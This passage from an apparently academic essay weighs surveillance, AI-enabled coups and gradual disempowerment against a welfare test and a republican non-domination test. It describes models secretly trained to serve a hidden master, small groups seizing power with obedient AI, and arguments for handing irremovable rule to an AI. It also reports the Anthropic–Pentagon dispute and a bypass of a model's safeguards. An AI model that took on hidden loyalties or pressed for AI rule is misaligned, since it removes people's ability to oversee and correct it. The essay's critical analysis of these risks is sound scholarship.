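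*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) concerned surveillance by a private company. A car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because his TransUnion credit report listed his name as a possible match for one on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. It had put similar alerts in the files of all 8,185 people in the lawsuit, but had sent reports on only 1,853 of them to other businesses during the period in question. The Court held that those 1,853 could sue for damages over the alerts but that the other 6,332 could not, comparing their files to a defamatory letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer.

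Under the welfare test, this is a reasonable place to draw the line for damages, because the 6,332 people had not lost anything yet. Under the non-domination test, they also have a complaint, because a credit bureau that can label people as possible terrorists has power over their access to loans and housing. They could not see or correct the label until they learned that it existed.

Standing is a rule about who may go to court, so judges can apply it without believing that unused power is harmless. But it leaves some powers without a check that republicans rely on. By contrast, in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights allowed a Russian publisher to challenge a system of phone interception without proving that anyone had listened to his calls. Under that ruling, people whom a secret surveillance law could affect may complain about the law's mere existence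 if their country offers no effective remedy. The court thus comes close to asking whether anything checks the power.

### Whether people behave differently

In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), a challenge to the US Army's surveillance of civilian political activity, the Supreme Court held that a "subjective chill" on people's speech was not enough to give plaintiffs standing to sue. Researchers have since tried to measure this effect objectively.

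Jonathon Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, used Snowden's leaks of June 2013 as a natural experiment. He compared the trend in monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects connected with terrorism, such as car bombs and the Taliban, before and after the leaks. Views fell by about 20 per cent, and a rising trend turned into a falling one. Groups of articles on less sensitive subjects showed no similar break. The traffic figures cannot show who stayed away or why, and interest in terrorism rises and falls with the news. But Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, who studied 282 Google search terms in eleven countries for *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, also found that after the leaks people made fewer searches that they thought might get them into trouble with the American government.

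In *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded a randomly chosen group of her 255 participants that the NSA monitors what citizens do online. All the participants then saw a Facebook post about American air strikes against the Islamic State and said whether they would comment on it or share it. The reminder mainly affected people who thought the surveillance was justified, making them less willing to speak when they believed that most others disagreed with them. Because the post was imaginary, their answers are weaker evidence of what people actually do than Wikipedia traffic is, but random assignment makes it easier to tell what caused the difference.

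In *Big brother*, Kiley Seymour and colleagues (2024) tested 54 people on how quickly they noticed a face that the researchers had hidden from conscious sight. Those who knew they were on camera noticed it almost a second sooner, although they reported little concern about being watched. Daragh Murray and colleagues (2024) interviewed people in Uganda and Zimbabwe, where surveillance can lead to arrest or worse. The interviewees described censoring themselves and avoiding contact with others.

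These effects all count as harms on the welfare test too, because a person who is afraid to read about a subject learns less, and everyone loses when journalists' sources stop talking. The studies therefore do not favour the republican view over the welfare view. A chilling effect, like the fear of having an account frozen, depends on what people believe. The NSA already had its power before Snowden's disclosures in June 2013, but readers were behaving normally. Republicans can reply that Snowden revealed a harm that already existed, and that the fall in traffic was an additional one.

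### When analysis becomes cheap

In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees for a population of about 16 million. It could still study only a minority of people closely, because employees had to listen to the tapes and read the letters. Computers made it easy to collect data long ago, but until recently most of what agencies collected went unread.

To illustrate the scale of the change with invented figures, suppose that an analyst costs $40 an hour and needs 20 minutes to read what one person writes in a day. Reading the messages of 100 million people would then cost about $1.3 billion a day and require more than four million analysts. If an AI model could do the same work for a fifth of a cent per person, it would cost $200,000 a day. As with harassment, the labour that surveillance required was an unplanned check on it. The owner of an archive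 too big to read had power over the few people it could afford to study, and AI extends that power to everyone in the archive.

AI also removes the need for staff who might object. When a surveillance programme needs thousands of analysts, any one of them can endanger it by refusing to take part or talking to a journalist, whereas a few officials could run an automated programme. Having a model read messages instead of a person makes little difference to the people being watched if officials can decide what the model looks for and whose names it reports.

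Face recognition brings the same change to policing. The software turns a face into a list of numbers and ranks stored photographs by how closely their numbers match it. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours, because a search had matched blurry footage of a shoplifter with his driving licence photograph. Such errors are likely when the database is large. With 10 million photographs and one false match per 100,000 comparisons, a search for someone who isn't in the database would return about 100 false matches. Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024 and agreed that officers would not arrest anyone based on a face recognition result alone.

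More accurate face recognition software would lead to fewer wrongful arrests, so it would clearly do better on the welfare test. But it would also let the police reliably name everyone at a demonstration, so without new checks it could make domination worse. The EU's AI Act limits this power directly by banning police from using live face recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnap victim or preventing a terrorist attack. A judge or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. The Act also bans AI systems that build face databases by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet or security cameras, without requiring proof that the scraping hurt anyone. The rules for searching recorded footage afterwards are looser, even though a demonstrator has almost as much to fear from being named a week later.

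### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026 Anthropic, which sold its AI model Claude to the US Defense Department, tried to limit this kind of surveillance by contract. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the appeals court's opinion, the company had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the Department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused on 26 February.

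On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. The Department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and stopped other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, from the federal court in Northern California, records Anthropic's position that Claude is not ready for safe use in mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government replied that the choice was not Anthropic's to make. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying that the Department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal". It also quotes Todd Blanche, a senior Justice Department official, as arguing that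 operational control belongs to the military, "not a tech company".

Even if mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal, the two sides could disagree about it because the term has no settled legal meaning. The Defense Intelligence Agency, for example, thought it was acting lawfully when it bought location data from Americans' phones. A contract for "any lawful use" allows whatever surveillance the Department believes the law allows. BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans* reports that the Department also pointed to its existing guidelines against such surveillance. Those guidelines are a form of self-restraint, since the Department can rewrite them.

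Anthropic sued in two courts because the Department had acted under two different laws, and the courts disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled on 27 August that they were "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order left the Department free to stop buying Claude. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused in April to suspend the other designation and upheld it 2–1 on 25 September. The majority said "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance the risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The judges also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

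On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

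### Is a supplier's refusal a check?

Anthropic's refusal meets one republican requirement because it came from outside the Department, so officials could not remove it just by changing their minds. But a check also has to hold when the power-holder is determined to get round it, and the Department could go to another supplier. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, an essay critical of the industry, notes that OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI quickly stepped in. Something similar happened after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the phone company Qwest reportedly refused to give the NSA its customers' call records without a court order. Other large phone companies cooperated, so Qwest's refusal protected only its own customers.

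Even if every supplier refused, citizens would have no control over the terms. Anthropic chose to prohibit mass surveillance of Americans and could choose to allow it, just as it had already loosened other terms, and the prohibition never covered foreigners. Anyone who relied on it would be like the slave who is safe only because two of his three masters are kind. In *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Guariglia (2026) welcomes the August ruling but similarly objects that people's privacy should not depend on what private companies decide.

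Blanche's argument therefore has some force for republicans, who should not want a company to decide what an elected government may do. Lazar made the same objection when Google and Apple decided how contact tracing would work. But declining to sell something is a much smaller power than controlling the buyer. The Department could leave Anthropic at a modest cost, and it did. If only one company could supply a model that the armed forces needed, or if the company could disable the model during an operation, its discretion would threaten democratic control.

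One person's refusal is a weak check on power, but many people prepared to refuse can be a real one, as citizens are when they know others will join them in resisting an unlawful order. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, which suggests that the industry has some norm of supporting those who refuse. That norm will not survive if the government can ruin whoever refuses first. Judge Lin's ruling is therefore about right, because it protects a supplier's right to refuse without giving the supplier a veto. The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the officials whose power needs checking decide the balance.

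The better remedy is a law that citizens can influence and courts can enforce. The Senate's draft defence bill would ban the use of AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the House had passed its own version of the bill, while the Senate's had only got through committee.

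Such a ban would still be hard to enforce if the Department watched people secretly. After *Clapper*, people who could not show that the Department was watching them would probably lack standing to sue, and after *TransUnion* Congress could not solve this simply by giving everyone a right to sue. The law would also need to give someone outside the Department, such as an independent inspector, access to its search records and the authority to stop a search without waiting for a complaint.

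## Loss of human power across society

The Defense Department could do without Anthropic because other suppliers were willing to take its place, but no government has yet been able to do without its population. Governments need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the police and the army, and companies need workers and customers. This gives people bargaining power, which AI could weaken in two ways. Governments and companies might gradually replace people with AI systems, without anyone planning it, until hardly anybody's cooperation mattered. Or a small group might use AI to seize power without the thousands of helpers it would once have needed.

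### How people could lose their leverage

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways people keep large institutions working more or less for their benefit. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have influence because institutions need them, since an economy or an army that badly neglects the people who run it will eventually fail. This second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. The paper argues that AI could remove it from the economy, culture and the state.

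In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. People can buy coffee because many others grow, ship and brew it, and because they earn money from their own work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people could move to others, but AI may compete with people at nearly all mental work. If it does, a firm that keeps its staff, or has people check every decision an AI system makes, will lose business to firms that don't. Once people expect AI to take over an occupation, they stop training for it, which gives employers another reason to automate. As wages shrink, people have less to spend, and firms have less reason to make what people want.

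A rough formula shows what this does to a general strike:

share of output lost = share of output that depends on human work × share of workers who stop

If 60 per cent of a country's output depends on human work, a strike by a third of workers cuts output by 20 per cent. If only 3 per cent depends on human work, the same strike cuts output by 1 per cent. This calculation probably understates the power of strikes today, because machines also stand idle when their operators leave, so the decline in that power would be even steeper.

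The cultural part of the argument starts from the way ideas and customs spread from person to person. A custom that ruins the people who practise it tends to disappear along with them, which limits how harmful a culture can become. AI systems that write news and songs and keep people company could spread ideas that don't depend on healthy people to survive. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in training data, and other companies' models can now take on the same personality. Sydney has done little damage, and the cultural part of the argument is the most speculative.

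The state depends on people for taxes, for its security forces, and for the officials and judges who apply its laws. Even a dictator needs police officers who could refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues attribute some of the growth of democracy to this dependence. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, had to educate their workforces under authoritarian rule and became democracies within two generations. AI could reduce the state's dependence on people if it produced most of the taxable wealth, did most of the policing and drafted the laws. Governments would have strong reasons to allow this, since rival states would be doing the same and software does not take bribes or build a following. AI might also enable governments to predict protests and stop them before they grew.

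Kulveit and colleagues think an unhealthy institution can damage a healthy one as easily as the healthy one can correct it. The tobacco industry used its profits to shape both laws and public attitudes, and companies that profit from replacing workers could do the same. Fixing the problem in one area can also move it to another. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people escape poverty but become dependent on a state that no longer needs them.

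Lovett's unconditional basic income would have the same weakness. It would let workers leave a domineering boss, but not the state that pays it. If wages have disappeared everywhere, a citizen who falls out with her government can escape only by moving to another country willing to support her.

### Who the dominator is

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a risk that no single agent causes. If a thousand firms each replace their accountants with software, no single firm could have imposed this loss of work on the profession at will or could reverse it. On Pettit's account, nobody dominates the accountants by putting them out of work, although a theorist of structural domination might say that the labour market does.

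The process can still put people under the power of agents that already exist. Suppose a government loses an election in 2035 and leaves office, partly because a third of the workforce would strike if it stayed and the police might refuse to protect it. In 2055 another government loses an election and leaves just as promptly, but only because its members believe they should. By then a strike would hardly affect output, and the machines that do the policing follow orders from whoever controls the ministry.

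Voters in 2055 have the same legal rights as voters in 2035, and their votes had the same effect, but they live under domination. The domination began before the election, when ministers realised that they could ignore the result and nothing external would stop them. Until then, weaker strikes and automated policing had created only a risk of domination. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the voters' condition as formal authority that persists after effective influence has gone.

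That paper also distinguishes disempowerment from ordinary delegation. People often hand decisions to others while keeping the ability to change the instructions or take the decisions back. A city that lets an AI system run its buses has lost nothing important if the council can replace the system next month. Humanity would be permanently disempowered only if people lost their influence and could not realistically recover it. Domination does not have to be permanent, so it could begin much earlier.

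People might grow richer while their share of economic and political influence shrinks, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. They expect that a state run largely by AI could have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. In what they call absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities. By the welfare test, absolute disempowerment is clearly harmful, but relative disempowerment would be an improvement, apart from the risk that it leads to the absolute kind.

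Some oil-producing countries already resemble the relative version. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if it lives mainly on income such as oil revenue and so has little need to tax its citizens' work. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on the use of AI models, warns that AI could turn other countries into rentier states, and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The claim is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose prosperity makes them better examples for a republican. A Saudi citizen pays no income tax on her salary and has free public health care, but she cannot vote the king out. If AI made everyone as comfortable and powerless as her, most people would be better off, but many of them would be less free.

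### Whether votes would be enough

In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib doubt that AI would have this effect on democracies. They argue that if AI displaced most workers, most voters would demand a share of the proceeds to avoid starving. Voters would spend the money on things they wanted, so companies would go on producing those things even if AI did all the work.

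Goldstein and Salib also reject the comparison with rentier states. Hazem Beblawi, the economist whose analysis Kulveit and colleagues rely on, applied the term only to states that live on income from abroad that few of their citizens help to collect. A country that taxed privately owned AI would still depend on the owners, who could refuse to pay or threaten to halt production. Norway has enormous oil wealth, and its government still answers to voters. Even if a single company owned all the AI, Goldstein and Salib think the majority could vote to seize its assets or tax it heavily. In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib likewise expect people to keep the power to vote and to regulate AI.

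Pensioners are good evidence for the view that votes can protect people who have little other leverage. Most no longer work and could hardly threaten a government with a strike, yet democracies spend a great deal on them because they vote. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and their children serve in the army and the police. Nobody knows how well their votes would protect them in a country where no one had any leverage besides the vote.

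The argument about owners is less persuasive because it gives leverage only to people who own AI. A vote to seize the assets of a company that runs the whole economy will also achieve nothing unless the company obeys it. Goldstein and Salib assume that election results would still bind the powerful, which is the point in dispute.

Goldstein and Salib discuss a theory of why the powerful accept elections. In a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, the rich fear that the poor will revolt, so they offer to share their wealth. The poor don't believe the offer, because the rich could withdraw it once the danger had passed. Extending the vote makes the promise credible, since voting rights are hard to take back. Goldstein and Salib accept that if the risk of revolution fell to zero, elites would have no special reason to share. But they think technology might equally put more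 dangerous weapons into ordinary people's hands, or that AI agents with goals of their own might want redistribution too.

If citizens can restrain their government only by threatening mass destruction, they are also at one another's mercy, which is little comfort to a republican. Nor is there much comfort in AI agents bargaining with the government, since they would bargain for what they want, which may not be what people want. The vote is probably the best protection people have against gradual disempowerment, but it protects them only if something would make a reluctant government respect the result.

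Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, raises a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He argues that gradual scenarios include every kind of feedback that makes matters worse and none that makes them better. In these scenarios, societies slide towards disaster without reflecting on what is happening or fighting over it, which is not how people have responded to earlier technologies. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it. Jedlička expects serious social conflict over AI, possibly before its most important effects arrive.

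He is probably right that people will resist. But resistance is one of the checks that AI may weaken, so its timing matters. While a strike can still cut output by 20 per cent, workers can use it to win laws and institutions that protect them later. The rough notes published as *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggest that because the process is slow, people could deal with problems as they emerge. That is a reasonable hope for problems people notice, such as hunger, but a loss of leverage is much harder to notice while incomes are rising.

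Researchers could look directly for a loss of human power. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of national income and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. A republican would also want to know how much damage a general strike could do, and how many people would have to cooperate for a government to defy its highest court.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also disputes who would lose power. It argues that if AI systems reliably do what their owners want, a small number of people will probably gain power over everyone else, and it guesses that this is ten times more likely than everybody losing power. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. The heads of leading governments and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and they are few enough to reach an agreement.

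Most of the numbers in this debate are guesses, but the argument about concentration of power is convincing, and it changes the republican diagnosis. If power does become concentrated, gradual disempowerment would produce dominators after all. They would be the owners, executives and officials on whom everyone else had come to depend. They could hold this power without having sought it, as the housing agency's director does with the override she inherited.

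### Seizing power with fewer people

Others might seek such power deliberately. In the sixteenth century the French writer Étienne de La Boétie observed that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, and gets the rest from the people who serve him. His point has often held in practice. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

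Dictators need people to carry out their orders, and there are limits to what most people will do. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries that AI will remove this obstacle. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he fears that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could operate an army of drones without anyone else's agreement.

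Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, describe three ways in which AI could help a small group seize power:

1. **Open loyalty:** A head of state, or the head of a company, replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey that person above anyone else.
2. **Secret loyalty:** Someone at an AI company trains its systems to serve a hidden master, and the government and the army then adopt them without knowing.
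3. **Exclusive access:** A few people have sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking, persuasion or designing weapons.

An example with invented figures shows how much difference this could make. Suppose that a coup needs the help of twenty commanders, and that each has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty agree is 0.8^20, or about 1 per cent. If AI systems replace eighteen of them, the chance that the other two agree is 0.8^2, or 64 per cent. Real officers do not decide independently, because they watch one another and often join whichever side seems to be winning. Even so, replacing commanders with AI systems leaves fewer people who could stop the coup by refusing to help.

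AI would also spare plotters the danger of looking for accomplices. Generals considering treason can't safely sound one another out, just as the two men who wanted to attack the jogger couldn't, and the generals have much more to lose. A leader with an obedient AI workforce doesn't have to sound anyone out, so he already has the power to act.

In this scenario the dominators are easy to identify, and they dominate people before any coup takes place. Suppose an executive has secretly trained the AI systems that run the country's army to be loyal to him. He dominates the country from the day he knows that an order from him would succeed, even if he never gives it. Parliament still sits and newspapers still criticise the government, but nobody else suspects that this depends on his restraint. Before the army adopted the systems, while he was still training them, the country faced only a risk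 of domination.

The welfare test also gives strong reasons to prevent this. Anyone willing to hide such a loyalty is a poor candidate for absolute power, and even a small chance of decades of tyranny is a very large expected loss. The two tests give different answers if the group takes over without bloodshed, governs competently and makes everyone richer. If such rule could be trusted to continue, a defender of the welfare test would have little to object to, but a republican would say that the country had lost its freedom, even though its master was kind.

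### Liberties by permission

The blogger Michael Dickens thinks artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any human, would have a similar effect even if nobody plotted a coup. In *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, Dickens (2026) argues that people are reasonably safe from coups and dictatorship at present because power is spread fairly evenly, with the most powerful person in the world having no overwhelming advantage over the tenth most powerful. ASI could give its controllers such an advantage, and people would then keep their civil liberties only if the controllers allowed it.

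Dickens does not write as a republican, but the situation described is a global version of Pettit's doorkeeper example. If people could speak freely only for as long as the controllers of ASI allowed it, they would not have liberty in the republican sense. The argument applies whether a company or a democratic government controls the ASI. Voters' liberties would be secure only if they could still remove leaders who did not want to leave.

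Dickens's conclusion depends on one group gaining such an advantage. This assumption is the argument's weak point, though it is not far-fetched. Several companies and countries are developing advanced AI, and they may restrain one another. Goldstein and Salib point out that no institution in history has had uncontested military and economic dominance, and that elections, the separation of powers and individual rights exist partly to prevent it. The United States had far greater firepower than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but failed to control either country, partly because it needed local people to cooperate. AI may reduce that need. Even if several groups did restrain one another, each might still dominate its own population.

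He outlines a way to avoid it:

1. Give everyone a personal AI assistant that is capable but not superintelligent.
2. Develop a slightly better AI, which must not be good enough to defeat all the existing assistants together.
3. Give everyone the better AI, and repeat.

A developer that kept the newest system for itself would then face a conflict it could not win against the rest of the world. Pettit called this kind of protection "antipower", which Hamilton explains as the ability to exercise reciprocal power over those who govern one's life.

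How small each improvement must be depends on who owns the computers. Suppose that the leading developer has a share *s* of the world's computing power, and that its new system gets *g* times as much out of each computer as the old one does. If strength simply adds up, the developer can defeat everyone else when

*g* > (1 − *s*) / *s*

To outmatch everyone else combined, a developer with 10 per cent of the computing power would need a system more than nine times as good as theirs, but a developer with 40 per cent would need one only one and a half times as good. The calculation assumes that everyone else unites against the developer, which they might not manage in time. Computing power would therefore have to be widely distributed, as well as AI systems.

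Dickens gives the gradual approach perhaps a 1 to 10 per cent chance of solving the problem of a developer who refuses to share. The approach probably would not help if attacking with AI proves easier than defending against it, because anyone could then use a personal system to do catastrophic damage. He prefers an international treaty to pause the development of dangerous AI, and notes that the gradual plan would need much the same inspections and enforcement. A treaty would also create a new source of power. If a single government could switch off every data centre in the world, other countries would need some control over that decision.

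### Checks on AI companies

Amodei ranks AI companies, including his own, among the possible culprits, below the Chinese Communist Party and other governments. The companies own large data centres, understand the most capable models best, and talk to tens or hundreds of millions of people a day. They mostly lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. In a podcast interview reported by Fortune (2026), he said he was at least somewhat uncomfortable with this concentration of power, which had come about "almost overnight, almost by accident".

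His discomfort is to his credit, but it does not restrain anyone. Republican theory suggests three questions about any proposed check on the companies:

1. Is the check external, so that it would hold even if the company's leaders wanted to get round it?
2. Can the people whom the company affects contest its decisions?
3. Can they leave?

None of the present checks makes leaving easier. A dissatisfied customer can usually switch to another chatbot, but someone whose bank, employer or government uses a model has much less choice, and nobody can opt out of a country in which a company has gained the means to seize power. Leaving protects people against a company's ordinary commercial power. For protection against other kinds of power, they must rely on external checks and the ability to contest decisions.

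| Check | Status in early December 2026 | External to the company? | Can people affected contest decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' own commitments | In use, but open to revision | No | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Arrangements announced in October and November 2026 | Partly | Not directly, but published findings help them object |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes, but companies write their own safety plans | Only through elected officials |
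| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Yes, with the same weakness | Only through elected officials |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Yes, including outside audits | Only through elected officials |
| White House Accord | Signed on 29 September 2026; voluntary | Only in part | No |

**Company commitments.** Amodei thinks that ordinary corporate governance is probably inadequate because it exists mainly to protect shareholders and prevent fraud. He suggests that companies might publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, not to let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability, and not to use their products for propaganda. Such promises make a breach easier to recognise, but a company can change its own promises, as Anthropic did when it loosened its terms for national security customers.

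**Embedded evaluators.** On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

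Evaluators who work inside a company are much more likely than outsiders who test only the public version of a model to discover a hidden loyalty or a group of executives with private access. However, they are there because the company invited them. They can tell the public what they find, but they can't order the company to stop. They are therefore a check only if publicity would bring consequences from customers, employees or the state.

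California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, follow them, and report serious incidents. It also protects whistleblowers. The law turns some of a company's promises into obligations, since the state's attorney general can seek penalties if the company breaks them. But the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons. Published, enforceable rules like these reduce domination on Lovett's account, but they fall short on the control account because the public has no share in writing them. And because SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of deaths and financial losses, it doesn't require companies to plan for a bloodless seizure of power.

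New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The state has already opened registration. Fines for a first violation will be at most $1 million, which would have little effect on a company worth more than a trillion dollars. The reports are probably the more important check, because they give officials time to act.

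Illinois went further in July 2026, when its governor signed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Voters in these three states can influence the laws through the people they elect, but people in Texas or Kenya who use the same models cannot.

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the President's preferred name for AI in general. The companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*, Center for AI Safety newsletter). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The commitments are voluntary and cover internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino,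 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. But an outside auditor who depends on the company for work may be reluctant to offend it. Arthur Andersen approved the energy company Enron's accounts in 2000 while earning more from Enron for other services than for the audit. A company's board is even less independent of the company than an outside auditor is.

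The accord could become a stronger check. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The board would be outside the companies, but if the President could choose and dismiss its members, it would not protect anyone from a President who wanted the companies' help to stay in power.

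The federal government has already shown that it can restrain an AI company without a law written for the purpose. In June 2026, Amazon told officials about a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 model. It raised its concerns with the Treasury Secretary, who was familiar with Mythos, another Anthropic model, because large banks planned to use it. According to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models and imposed export controls that led the company to take them offline entirely.

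This is the most external check in the table, and it worked within hours. But it had no settled procedure or published standard of evidence, and it gave Anthropic and its customers no realistic chance to object beforehand. Officials who can switch off a company's main products at 90 minutes' notice also need to be checked, because they could use that power to make a company more cooperative in other matters as well as to protect the public.

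Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and is a former OpenAI board member, told Axios that neither industry nor government should have full control. She called the laws in New York, California and Illinois a good first step, and wants audits, legal liability and a government agency with enough technical skill to question the companies closely. She also thinks inspectors should assess the most capable models inside each company regularly, perhaps every quarter, instead of waiting for a release. Checks before a release are likely to be rushed because companies are in a hurry to launch, and people inside a company could misuse an unreleased model.

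Regular inspection is especially useful against a seizure of power, because a group with exclusive access to a model has a strong incentive not to release it. Inspectors would need to look for hidden loyalties in the model and find out who can give it secret instructions. They should also report to the legislature and be able to go to court, because the head of the executive might be giving those instructions.

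## Rule by a benevolent AI

Inspectors who look for hidden loyalties in AI systems are trying to stop people from using AI to rule over others. Some people who work on AI would accept rule by an AI itself, provided it was benevolent. Suppose one AI system governed every country, and nobody could overrule or remove it. It ended war and extreme poverty, treated people fairly and let them live much as they pleased. Judged by welfare, this might be the best thing that ever happened to humanity, but it would fail the non-domination test because everyone on Earth would have a master.

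### The handover debate

People in the AI industry call the idea "handoverism". The essayist Scott Alexander discussed it sympathetically in "Against Against Handover" in October 2026. As Parekh (2026) explains his terms in *AI*, successionists think AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even at the expense of human interests. Handoverists put human interests first, but think that giving aligned AIs control may serve those interests best. An aligned AI is, roughly, one that reliably aims at what people want or what is good for them.

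Alexander's five versions of handover are called Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. If the names are a guide, they differ in ways that matter to a republican, since a president can lose office and a night watchman only keeps the peace. In the God version, which has no such limits, people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned, and tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes this passage and takes the God version to be the one Alexander favours.

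Some people expect AI to rule humanity but do not want it to. Teslo, a scientist and writer, met someone building AI at a large company who expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. The developer did not prefer this outcome, but thought it much better than everybody dying. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes a similar resignation across the industry in *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026). He told an audience at Harvard that people share the view because they think AI rule is inevitable, not because they think it is good (*OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, The Harvard Crimson, 2026).

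Teslo objects that it is hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it. She also doubts that anyone could show that the AI was benevolent. A republican would press the first objection even if the AI were shown to be benevolent. People under the AI could speak, travel and worship freely only because it let them. On Lazar's measures, no domination could be more severe, because the AI would have power over every choice and nobody could emigrate to escape it.

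### What an irremovable ruler adds

The case for accepting the AI's rule starts with competence. According to Mills (2026) in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, supporters argue that once AI demonstrably cures diseases and prevents disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to driving much less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer. Nearly five million children under five die every year, mostly from causes that doctors know how to prevent or treat. On the strict version of the priority claim, people would have to refuse a ruler who could save all these children, which is very hard to accept.

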